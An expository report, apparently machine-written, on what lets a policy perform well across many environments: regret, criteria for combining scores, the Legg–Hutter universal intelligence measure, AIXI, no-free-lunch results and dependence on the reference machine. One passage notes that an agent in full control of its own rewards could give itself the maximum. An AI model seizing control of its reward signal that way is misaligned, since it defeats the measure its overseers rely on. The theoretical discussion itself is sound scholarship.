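# Which properties let a policy perform well across a wide variety of environments

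## Policies, environments and measures of performance

In the theory of artificial agents, a policy is a rule that turns what an agent has seen so far into its next action. Thermostats and chess programs both follow policies. Many policies suit one task and fail when the task changes. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) observes that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess were altered, while Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until engineers reworked it. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) and decision theory study what lets a policy carry over from one environment to another. Since about 2024, a series of theorems has also addressed this question, using a policy's scores to derive what it must contain.

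### The loop and its vocabulary

A policy and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and perhaps a reward, which is a number indicating how good the present situation is. The policy responds with an action, the environment responds to that action, and the cycle continues. The history is the record of everything exchanged so far. Formally, a policy π assigns to each history a probability for every possible next action, and an environment μ assigns to each history a probability for every possible next observation and reward. Since the environment issues the rewards, the task is part of the environment, so a different task requires a different environment.

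*Universal Intelligence* illustrates the loop with a coin game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether they will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is $1 (both coins) for a correct guess and $0 for a wrong one. "Always guess 1" is a policy. So is "guess whichever number has come up most often so far", which, unlike the first, uses the history.

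The return is the total reward in one run, so a lucky player might finish ten rounds with a return of $7 and an unlucky one with $3. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected return. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so always guessing 1 has a value of $5 over ten rounds, and no policy has a higher value.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines a policy's regret as the expected return of the best possible policy for the same environment minus the policy's own expected return. Suppose that each coin now lands heads nine times in ten, so two heads come up with probability 0.81 and one head with probability 0.18. Over ten rounds, always guessing 1 earns $1.80 on average and always guessing 2, the best policy, earns $8.10, so the regret of always guessing 1 is $6.30. Regret is a demanding measure because the best policy for these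 coins doesn't have to learn that they are biased. A player who learns by counting heads must make the first guess without any data, and for any first guess there are coins for which another guess has higher expected winnings.

Adding up rewards also requires a choice about how much early rewards count relative to later ones. *Universal Intelligence* compares an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round for good. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer draws level at round 640 and then stays ahead. The usual way to express a preference between them is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward i rounds away by γ to the power i. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten rounds away counts for about 0.42, and the discounted average per round is 0.90 for the fast starter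 and roughly 0.21 for the explorer. At γ = 0.999 the explorer leads by 0.94 to 0.90, so the ranking of the same two agents depends on γ. No single γ suits every task, because a horizon long enough for tic-tac-toe is too short for chess.

A goal-conditioned policy receives a description of the goal as a second input, alongside the history. Suppose the coin player is told before each round whether to win or lose it. With fair coins, a policy that follows the instruction guesses 1 when told to win, which works half the time, and 0 when told to lose, which works three times in four. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) scores such policies without using reward. It requires the probability that the policy achieves each goal to be at least (1 − δ) times the best attainable probability, where δ is a permitted failure rate that takes the place of regret. A player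 who always guesses 1 loses when told to with probability 1/2, while the best attainable probability is 3/4, and so meets the requirement only if δ is at least 1/3.

### Three kinds of process

Most of the theory assumes one of three kinds of environment. In a Markov decision process, the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action, so the latest observation (the "state") contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. A controlled Markov process is a Markov decision process without a reward function or discount factor. Richens and colleagues use it because they want to give one policy many goals in the same environment. In a partially observed process, the state is hidden and the policy sees only a signal that depends on it, so earlier observations may also matter. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability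 and Stochasticity* (2026) studies this harder case and also lets the policy randomise.

The coin game can be of the first or the third kind, depending on whether the player knows the bias. Past tosses are useful only if the bias is hidden, because each toss is then evidence about it.

The same point applies to whole collections of environments. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) identify each environment in such a collection by a "context", such as the random seed that generates a level of a video game. The context stays fixed within a run but may change between runs. When the policy cannot see the context, the collection is formally a single partially observed environment whose hidden state includes it. A policy that looks only at the latest observation therefore often cannot adapt, however good its individual reactions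 are.

### Why the environment class matters

The environment class is the set of environments used to judge a policy, and a score means little unless the reader knows the class. Suppose the class is a set of mazes and the score records whether the policy ever reaches the exit. If no maze contains a loop, a policy can solve all of them by following the left wall, because the walls within a walker's reach form one continuous line that runs in and out of every dead end and passes the exit. This rule needs no map, no memory of earlier turns and no knowledge of where the exit is. A perfect score on a million such mazes would be almost no evidence that a policy can plan, because a policy that only follows the left wall would also get one.

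The left-wall rule reaches the exit of any loop-free maze, but small changes to the set-up undo this success. If a maze contains a free-standing block and the walker starts beside it, the rule may lead round the block for ever, whereas a policy that records where it has been can break away. If the mazes stay loop-free but the score counts steps, the rule still reaches the exit but often scores worse than a policy that has the route stored. A claim that any policy that does well must have property P is therefore always relative to a class of environments and a score.

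Enlarging the class of environments does not automatically help. Kirk and colleagues doubt that anyone can improve generalisation in every case without further assumptions, since a change that helps in some environments may do harm in others. They note that it is easy to construct collections of environments in which nothing a policy learns in one is useful in the next.

### Combining scores over environments

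Once a policy has a score in each environment, those scores still have to be combined into one overall score. For example, three gambling machines look alike, and each has a green lever and a red lever. The green lever always pays 0.4 per round. The red lever pays 1.0 per round on machine A and 0.6 on machine B, but on machine C the first pull breaks the machine, which never pays again. One policy always pulls the green lever, and the other always pulls the red lever.

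| Policy | A | B | C | Equal-weight average | Worst case | Long-run shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.6 on A, 0.2 on B, 0 on C |
| Red | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 on all three |

The weighted average, the most common criterion, favours red. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* multiplies the value in each environment by that environment's probability and adds up the results. The Legg–Hutter measure of universal intelligence does the same with weights that favour simple environments. Which policy wins depends on the weights, so the same green policy would beat the same red one if machine C had more than half the weight and the other two machines shared the rest equally.

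An average can also hide a complete failure in one environment. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) gives an example with five environments, where any score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 in every environment. Five others each score 0 in a different environment and 100 in the other four, for an equal-weight average of 80. Each of these five therefore ranks above the policy that always succeeds. Changing the weights does not help, because at least one of the five will always average 80 or more.

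The worst-case criterion ranks policies only by their lowest score, so green comes first. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) finds that this criterion generally leads to conservative policies, which makes sense because the rewards on A and B could rise a thousandfold without changing the choice. In an extreme example from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, one policy scores 0 in both of two environments, while another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The worst-case criterion selects the policy that scores 0 because its lowest score is higher.

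A common fix is minimax regret, which applies the worst case to regret instead of the raw score by choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Green's largest regret is 0.6, on machine A, and red's is 0.4, on machine C, so minimax regret selects red. It also makes the sensible choice in both of the numerical cases above. More generally, *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* proves that if all scores fall into a success band and a failure band, the gap between the bands is wider than either band, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimax regret selects such a policy.

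Without the condition on the width of the bands, minimax regret can select a policy that fails in some environment over one that succeeds in all of them. If any payment counts as success on the lever machines, green succeeds on all three and red fails on C. Minimax regret still selects red, because the spread within success (0.4 to 1.0) is larger than the gap between success and failure (0 to 0.4).

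The long-run criterion gives no weight to early rounds, so a policy can waste its first million and still satisfy it. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) calls a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if its value converges to the best attainable value in every environment of the class, and weakly so if only the running averages converge. Red passes this test, and green fails it on A and B. Red passes on machine C even though the machine breaks, because the criterion compares a policy with the best that anyone could still do from the position it has reached. Once the machine is broken, the best attainable reward is zero, so red's shortfall is also zero. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) raises this objection, noting that a policy can satisfy the weak version by entering an inescapable trap where rewards are low but the optimal behaviour is simple.

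Even so, no deterministic policy achieves the strong version over all computable environments, according to a theorem reported in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* leaves the choice of a good criterion for generally intelligent agents as an open question.

Machine C is a problem for every one of these criteria because the only way to learn what the red lever does is to pull it. No policy that starts without knowing which machine it faces can do as well as possible on all three. Theorists often exclude such cases by assumption. Richens and colleagues, for example, require that some sequence of actions lead from every state to every other. Their results then hold for worlds in which mistakes are reversible, which is a substantial restriction when applying them to the actual world.

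### What a policy does and how it is built

All of these criteria depend only on behaviour. Russell and Subramanian distinguish the agent function, which is the abstract mapping from what the agent has perceived to what it does, from the agent program, which implements that mapping on some machine. Many programs can implement the same function. For example, the player who guesses the most frequent number of heads could keep three running totals. Another player could use a lookup table that lists the same guess for every possible sequence of tosses, which would need about 1.7 billion entries for twenty rounds. Both players would make the same guesses and get the same score under any of these criteria, even though only the first has a small procedure for learning from experience.

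Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function a designer uses to judge an agent as external to the agent. A successful program may or may not contain a representation of that function, so a high score on some measure does not show that the policy represents the measure internally.

A policy's scores may still tell us something about its internal structure, because real machines have limited memory and time, which rule out many programs. Russell and Subramanian give the example of tournament chess on a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. No program can play the ideal game on that machine, so one has to look for the best program that fits. A table with billions of entries would not fit. Such limits, together with a demanding enough class of environments, may force a policy to have agent structure (a world model, a planning process and a representation of what it values),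 but this is a conjecture.

The rest of this report considers three questions. The first is how to measure general competence, given that every way of combining scores has some fault. The second is what information a policy must have and how it must act to be generally competent, regardless of the program that produces it. The third is whether such a policy must choose actions for the sake of reward, or can do as well by treating reward as information about the task, or with no reward signal at all.

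## The Legg–Hutter measure of universal intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single number to measure how well a policy performs across environments. They call it universal intelligence and write it as Υ (the Greek letter upsilon). It is a weighted sum of the policy's values in every environment that a computer could simulate, with larger weights for simpler environments.

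### From a verbal definition to a formula

*Universal Intelligence* starts from ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists. These describe an individual interacting with an environment. They mention success or adjustment, which presupposes a goal, and they stress learning, which would be pointless if the individual already knew the environment. Legg and Hutter condense the ten definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This sentence omits planning, memory and abstract reasoning because Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whichever ones an agent has.

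To formalise their definition, Legg and Hutter need a way to tell an arbitrary agent what its goal is. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it would work only for agents that understand language, which excludes even dogs. So they use reward, much as an animal trainer uses treats. In a narrow sense every agent then has the same goal, but the environment determines what earns reward, which can be winning at chess or solving a puzzle. (Whether a high-scoring policy must have reward as its aim is a separate question.) They acknowledge that, as a drawback, an agent may score badly either because it cannot do the task or because it never worked out what the task was.

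Legg and Hutter define the "wide range of environments" as the set E of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. This includes games of chance, because a short program can calculate the probabilities of fair coin tosses even though no program can predict the outcomes. Allowing every probability distribution would add environments with no finite description, most of which would have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter add that no known law of physics falls outside the computable class.

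Legg and Hutter formalise the "ability to achieve goals" as the value V(π, μ), the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. They don't discount rewards, because the ranking of agents would depend on the discount factor γ. Instead, they admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. An environment that gives a reward in every round forever must therefore give smaller and smaller rewards, for instance at most 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on. Each environment thus sets its own trade-off between early and late rewards.

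The environments cannot all have equal weight because there are infinitely many of them, so Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those numbers and gives 58 next. If preferring simple explanations is part of intelligence, a measure of intelligence should reward it on average, and giving simple environments more weight does this.

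The intelligent choice need not turn out well every time. In another of their examples, a man points to $10 notes one after another, asks "Yes or No?", and hands over the note whenever the answer is yes. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player says yes, but this time the man shoots the player. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might have said no and survived, but that would not make the answer intelligent.

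### Kolmogorov complexity and the weights

The formula needs a measure of how simple an environment is. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine, print it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. Legg and Hutter extend K to environments by numbering all the computable environments and taking the complexity of each environment's number.

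Changing the reference machine changes the K of every string by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. This change can still reverse the ranking of two policies.

Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, which gives

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E.

Legg and Hutter use a type of reference machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

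Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. These figures are invented because nobody can compute the real ones. A specialist earns the maximum reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist earns half the maximum in every environment.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
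| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Υ** | | **about 0.001** | **about 0.079** |

The generalist scores about eighty times as high. But a policy that earned 0.64 in the 3-bit environment and nothing in the other two would score 0.080 and beat the generalist, so how much Υ rewards breadth depends on the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the rest. No single environment above 100 bits can change Υ by even 10⁻³⁰.

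Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An environment with many intricate relationships is easy if it gives the same reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses that describe the environment, and an agent has to form such hypotheses before it knows which details affect its reward.

Because it weights environments unequally, Υ also avoids an objection that *Universal Intelligence* attributes to Edmonds, among others. The objection is that "no free lunch" theorems seem to rule out universal intelligence, since they show that all methods do equally well on average over all problems. The standard versions of these theorems assume that every problem counts equally, so they do not apply to Υ.

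The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) do not accept the appeal to Occam's razor. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, they welcome the idea of judging decisions over a wide range of environments but know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Some bias toward simple environments is unavoidable, because infinitely many weights can have a finite total only if all but finitely many of them are tiny, and only finitely many environments fall below any given complexity. But this doesn't explain why the weight should halve with every bit of complexity. The argument from intelligence tests doesn't explain it either, and that argument concerns what people regard as intelligent, so it doesn't show that the world is simple.

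### The ladder of agents

*Universal Intelligence* tests the formula on a series of agents whose ranking seems obvious. An agent that acts at random scores low because it fails to exploit even simple regularities, although it still collects reward in environments that give reward whatever the agent does. Deep Blue also scores very low because, although its value in chess is close to the maximum, chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

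The next agent, unlike the earlier ones, learns. It keeps a table of observations and actions, with statistics on the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. Almost every environment has some regularity that such a table can capture, so Legg and Hutter rank this agent above both the random one and Deep Blue.

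However, it fails in a game that rewards the agent only for doing the opposite of what it did last time. The agent gets no observations from the game, and the table has no column for the agent's own previous action. A second learner adds memory by basing its statistics on the last two actions, observations and rewards, so it can discover that alternating earns rewards.

Both learners still consider only the next reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate this problem with a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down in the following round gives a large one. In their example, climbing and then sliding yields more than five times the reward of resting for two rounds, but both learners rest unless a random action makes them climb. A third learner plans ahead by maximising the estimated sum of the next two rewards, so it climbs.

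The ranking of the three learners is plausible, but the argument for it is informal. A larger table takes longer to fill, and because total reward is bounded, much of the reward may be gone before the table is useful. In environments where the smallest table suffices, the agent with the longer memory could well score lower. Legg and Hutter claim only that the order holds "in general", and they concede that more complex agents are usually hard to rank. They don't know where humans would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so they think it possible that people score no higher than some learning algorithms.

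### How AIXI works

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the memory to the whole history, the hypotheses to every computable environment and the planning to the entire future. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) first combines all the environments into a single "mixture" environment, weighting each by its prior probability, and then defines AIXI as the policy with the highest value in that mixture.

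Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version, for an agent with a lifetime of m rounds, as one line. In round k, AIXI takes the action

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

where a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, U is the reference machine and ℓ(q) is the length of program q. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program that reproduces the history so far and then continues with one particular future, and shorter programs count for more. A program that has made a wrong prediction drops out, and this elimination is how AIXI learns. The square bracket contains the total reward in the future under consideration. The sums and maxima to its left do the planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might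 send next, and each maximum picks the best action at that point, down to the last round.

An example with two environments shows how the parts work together. In both, the left lever gives a reward of 0.01 per round. The right lever gives nothing in the first environment, which has a complexity of 3 bits, and 0.03 per round in the second, which has 5 bits. (These numbers are again invented.) The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the first environment starts with a probability of 0.8. With one round left, pulling right earns 0.006 on average and pulling left earns 0.01, so the agent pulls left. With ten rounds left, always pulling left earns 0.10. If the agent instead tries the right lever once, it learns which environment it is in and can then use the better lever. That earns 0.09 in the first environment and 0.30 in the second, or 0.132 on average, so the agent starts by pulling right. Exploration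 follows from planning with uncertain hypotheses, without a separate instruction to explore, and it stops once the information is no longer worth the reward given up to get it.

The proof that AIXI has the highest possible Υ takes one line. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, observe that a policy's value in a mixture equals the weighted sum of its values in the individual environments. With weights of 2^(−K(μ)), that sum is Υ. AIXI is defined as the best policy in this mixture, so it also has the highest Υ. In the example, the exploring policy has a weighted sum of about 0.0206 and always pulling left has about 0.0156, the same ratio as 0.132 to 0.10.

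Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ordering of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence. The top score also doesn't make AIXI the best agent in every environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, states explicitly that AIXI is optimal only for the weighted average. For example, in the first environment above, exploring yields 0.01 less than always pulling left.

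AIXI is also impossible to build, because no program can compute K in general. For the same reason, Legg and Veness (2011) look for a computable substitute for Υ in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. AIXI considers only computable environments, so it cannot represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI, since AIXI is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and share it with others of their kind.

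### What the definition leaves out

Like the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot distinguish its typed conversation from a human's, Υ depends only on behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block objected to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter accept in *Universal Intelligence* that the same objection applies to Υ. They reply that a machine with a very high Υ can solve a huge range of problems, and that they care about this ability whether it comes from a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

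At least mathematically, Block's table could achieve a near-perfect Υ. Because total reward cannot exceed 1, the reward that AIXI can still expect shrinks towards zero as a run goes on. A finite table that copies AIXI's actions for the first n rounds and acts arbitrarily afterwards can therefore come as close to the maximum Υ as desired, if n is large enough. So a near-perfect Υ by itself does not imply that a policy learns or plans internally.

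John Searle objects that a system could behave intelligently without understanding anything, like a person in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding improves performance in some well-defined situation, Υ already measures it, and if it never does, it is irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. They say the same about consciousness, creativity and emotion. This is a fair defence of Υ as a measure of performance, but it will not persuade someone who thinks "intelligence" means more than performance.

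The measure also ignores computation time. Ray Kurzweil and Pei Wang, among others, include limited resources in their definitions of intelligence, which Legg and Hutter consider "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition need not mention them, and if they are avoidable, it would be odd to deny that a vastly more powerful computer was intelligent merely because it used more resources. They add that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. Their first argument is weakened by the formal setup, in which the environment waits for the agent's action. A policy that needs a billion years per move loses nothing there, but it would be useless in the physical world. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) derives a measure from Υ that accounts for computation,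 in which agents must manage a time budget.

Υ also doesn't depend on where a policy came from, whether a programmer wrote it, training produced it, or a human is pressing buttons. This fits awkwardly with a remark in *Universal Intelligence* that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. A policy with stored answers earns reward from the first round, and that reward counts toward Υ like any other. Genewein and colleagues deal with this problem by treating a model's architecture and training procedure together as the counterpart of AIXI, since AIXI is a learning algorithm. A trained model should instead be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data.

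### Reward as the carrier of every goal

Legg and Hutter anticipate the objection that the universe does not provide rewards, let alone rewards with a fixed upper limit. They agree that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and that humans make this interpretation internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system between agent and environment. They include the goal system in the environment for simplicity. They keep it out of the agent because an agent in full control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which would make its score meaningless.

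A more basic objection, mostly aimed at reinforcement learning in general, is that some goals can't be expressed as a single number. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who expresses a goal as a Markov reward function, in which reward depends only on the current situation and action, has to accept five axioms about preferences. These axioms exclude goals involving incomparable or incommensurable values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that such functions cannot easily express preferences that extend over time, like the desire to keep a promise.

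The point about promises barely affects Υ, because its environments can base a reward on the entire history. An environment could give a reward of 0 until the promise falls due and then 1 if the agent has kept it. Incommensurable values are a bigger problem. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to preferences between gambles over whole runs. A numerical score for each run can represent these preferences only if they satisfy four axioms, so no environment in E corresponds to a goal that violates one of them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a more general class of utility functions, which allows a wider range of goals but still gives each outcome a single number.

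Because the measure equates success with reward, a policy that reliably earned as little as possible would score below the random agent, even though finding the worst action can take as much skill as finding the best. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that inverting the rewards would turn this policy into a maximiser. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021), which extends the measure to negative rewards, compares such a policy to someone who gets every question wrong in a true-or-false test and so presumably knows all the answers. It still gives these policies negative scores, because the aim is to measure performance.

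## How the choice of environments decides which policies score well

Υ avoids the no-free-lunch theorems only because it weights environments unequally. Someone has to choose those weights, and different choices favour different policies.

### No free lunch

In one game, a policy pulls one of two levers in each of three rounds. A table, fixed before play starts, lists whether each lever would give a reward of 1 or 0 in each round. The table has six entries, so there are 64 possible tables. In each round, the policy sees only the reward from the lever it pulled.

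Suppose that all 64 tables have equal weight and that the left lever pays in round one. This rules out 32 tables. Each lever pays in round two in 16 of the remaining 32, so the first payment doesn't help predict the second. The same holds after any history, because each pull reveals an entry the policy has not seen, and half of the remaining tables have a 1 there. Every policy therefore averages one half per round, or 1.5 over the game.

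Two policies show how the averages even out. Both start with the left lever. One stays with the same lever after a payment and switches after a 0, while the other does the opposite. In four of the tables, the "steady" ones, each lever pays the same amount in all three rounds.

| Policy | Average over 4 steady tables | Average over the other 60 | Average over all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay after a payment | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
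| Switch after a payment | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.50 |

The first policy looks sensible because people expect levers to be steady. Its losses on the other 60 tables exactly cancel its gains on these four.

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known result of this kind in 1997, for search problems. A search method tries the points of a finite set one by one, never repeating a point, to find where an unknown function is highest. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) explains that if all functions count equally, no method does better on average than random search. It also reports a later result by Igel and Toussaint, that all methods perform identically on every performance measure if and only if rearranging a function's values among the points never changes its probability. So one method can do better than another only if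 some arrangements of the same values are more probable than others.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that experience cannot supply the weights from scratch, because learning which problems tend to occur is itself a learning problem, with its own no-free-lunch theorem. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population has an inborn rule that answers any number from 0 to 18 with a number in the same range. Each day, all the creatures are given the same number, and only those that answer with that number survive. If the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors get these three right. But if the first generation contained every possible rule equally often, only one survivor in 19 gets a new number right on day four, which is no better than chance. Selection improves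 the odds on new numbers only if the initial population was already biased towards suitable rules.

### How much a preference for simplicity helps

Everitt and colleagues also consider weights that halve for each added bit of complexity, as in Υ, instead of equal weights. Some search methods then do better than others if the set of points is large enough, and how large it must be depends on the reference machine. But for every method, the expected number of points it must try before finding the maximum still grows in proportion to the size of the set.

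The reason is that some simple functions are hard to search. A needle-in-a-haystack function is 0 everywhere except at one point, where it is 1. With a million points, a program for such a function needs only a fixed number of bits plus about 20 for the needle's position, whereas a typical random function with values 0 and 1 needs about a million bits. Yet a searcher who has no idea where the needle is must try half the points on average, because each 0 rules out only one point. Needle functions are simple enough that their combined share of the weight never falls below a fixed level, however many points there are, so the average search time stays proportional to the number of points.

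Everitt and colleagues add an argument that covers any search method a program can carry out. A short program can simulate the method on every function and pick the one on which the method does worst. This function is therefore not much more complex than the method, so its weight also stays above a fixed level. For a method that takes 100 bits to describe, however, that level is of the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Everitt and colleagues warn against making too much of the result. A method that tries 1% of the points and one that tries half of them would both satisfy the theorem.

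Favouring simple problems thus allows some policies to outperform others, but it does not ensure that skilful policies do so by much. Everitt and colleagues conclude that complexity alone does not capture how hard a problem is, and they leave finding a better criterion to future work.

### Why the reference machine matters more for action than for prediction

The choice of reference machine matters fairly little for prediction. When a simplicity-weighted prior is used to predict a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, the number of errors is bounded by a multiple of the sequence's complexity, and changing the machine changes that bound only by a constant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes how algorithmic information theorists therefore rely only on theorems that hold for every universal machine. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) extends the guarantee to predictors trained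 on one machine's weighting and tested on another's. The constants can be large, though. If the complexities assigned by the two machines differ by up to c bits, the bound multiplies the training error by on the order of 4^c, which is about a million for c = 10.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter show that AIXI may never recover from a bad prior. A predictor sees the correct answer after every prediction, so the data eventually outweigh a bad prior, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict those results, but if its prior is wrong about an action it never tries, nothing corrects the error.

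The first example, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a lifetime of m rounds and two possible actions. It uses a new reference machine on which every program starts with m additional bits. If the k-th of these bits is 1, the machine swaps the agent's k-th action for the other one before passing it to the environment. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so all the scrambled versions of a given environment are equally probable. The agent therefore expects the same rewards whatever it does, which makes every policy optimal and leaves AIXI's behaviour to depend entirely on how it breaks ties. However, an agent that lives longer than m rounds is no longer indifferent.

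The dogmatic prior does more damage, because it can make AIXI follow almost any policy. Leike and Hutter start with a computable policy, such as "do nothing", and define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows that policy. Once the agent deviates, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, a state they call hell. This environment belongs to the class that their version of AIXI considers, which is slightly wider than Legg and Hutter's set E.

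Next, they combine the two, giving the hell environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is small, such as 0.01. Every environment still has some weight, so the result counts as a universal prior. The agent is now about 99% sure that doing anything will lead to hell. This belief never weakens while the agent does nothing, because the two components produce the same observations with the same probabilities until it acts.

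The last step compares the values of doing something and doing nothing, which Leike and Hutter scale to lie between 0 and 1. Doing something is worth at most 0.0099, since there is only about a 1% chance of avoiding hell. Doing nothing is worth whatever the usual mixture predicts, so AIXI does nothing as long as that prediction exceeds 0.01. If the real environment gives a reward of 0.05 per round for doing nothing and 1 per round for anything else, an agent that has learned to expect 0.05 will never discover that it could get 1.

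An agent that plans ahead can do badly even at prediction. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI follows the dogma because it expects to be punished later for deviating, so it earns 1/3 per round on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem because later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

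### Consequences for Υ and for Pareto optimality

Even a moderate change of reference machine can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, the specialist, which earns reward only in the 10-bit environment, scored far below the generalist. On a machine that swaps the complexities of the 3-bit and 10-bit environments, the specialist scores 0.125, while the generalist still scores 0.079.

Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible Υ on another. They also keep AIXI fixed and choose a measure that gives nearly all the weight to one environment, where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If that environment has a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and some very simple policies score at least 0.999. For any computable policy, including doing nothing,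 there is a machine on which its Υ is almost the highest possible. So Υ gives a definite ranking once the machine is fixed, but AIXI is guaranteed to rank first only on the machine it was built on.

One way to avoid the problem would be to use a criterion without weights, such as Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This can rule out bad policies when the class is small. For example, red pays more than green on lever machines A and B from the first section, so green is not Pareto optimal if the class contains only those two. Hutter had shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal on any reference machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

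Leike and Hutter suppose that a rival does better than a given policy in some environment. The two policies must then act differently after some history. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts like the given policy, and 0 forever otherwise. The given policy does better than the rival there, so the rival does not do at least as well in every environment. The same construction works against any rival. A program for the buddy environment only has to store a finite history and one action, so it exists even if no program can compute the policy. The construction also doesn't require an especially large class of environments, because each buddy environment is a partially observed process with finitely many states.

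### Environments as voters

Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* addresses a different fault, which is that environments of up to 100 bits determine almost all of an agent's Υ. Alexander compares agents in pairs and treats each environment as a vote for the agent that earns more reward there, or for a tie. A reward lead of 10,000 counts no more than a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by noting that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by a constant produces an equivalent environment.

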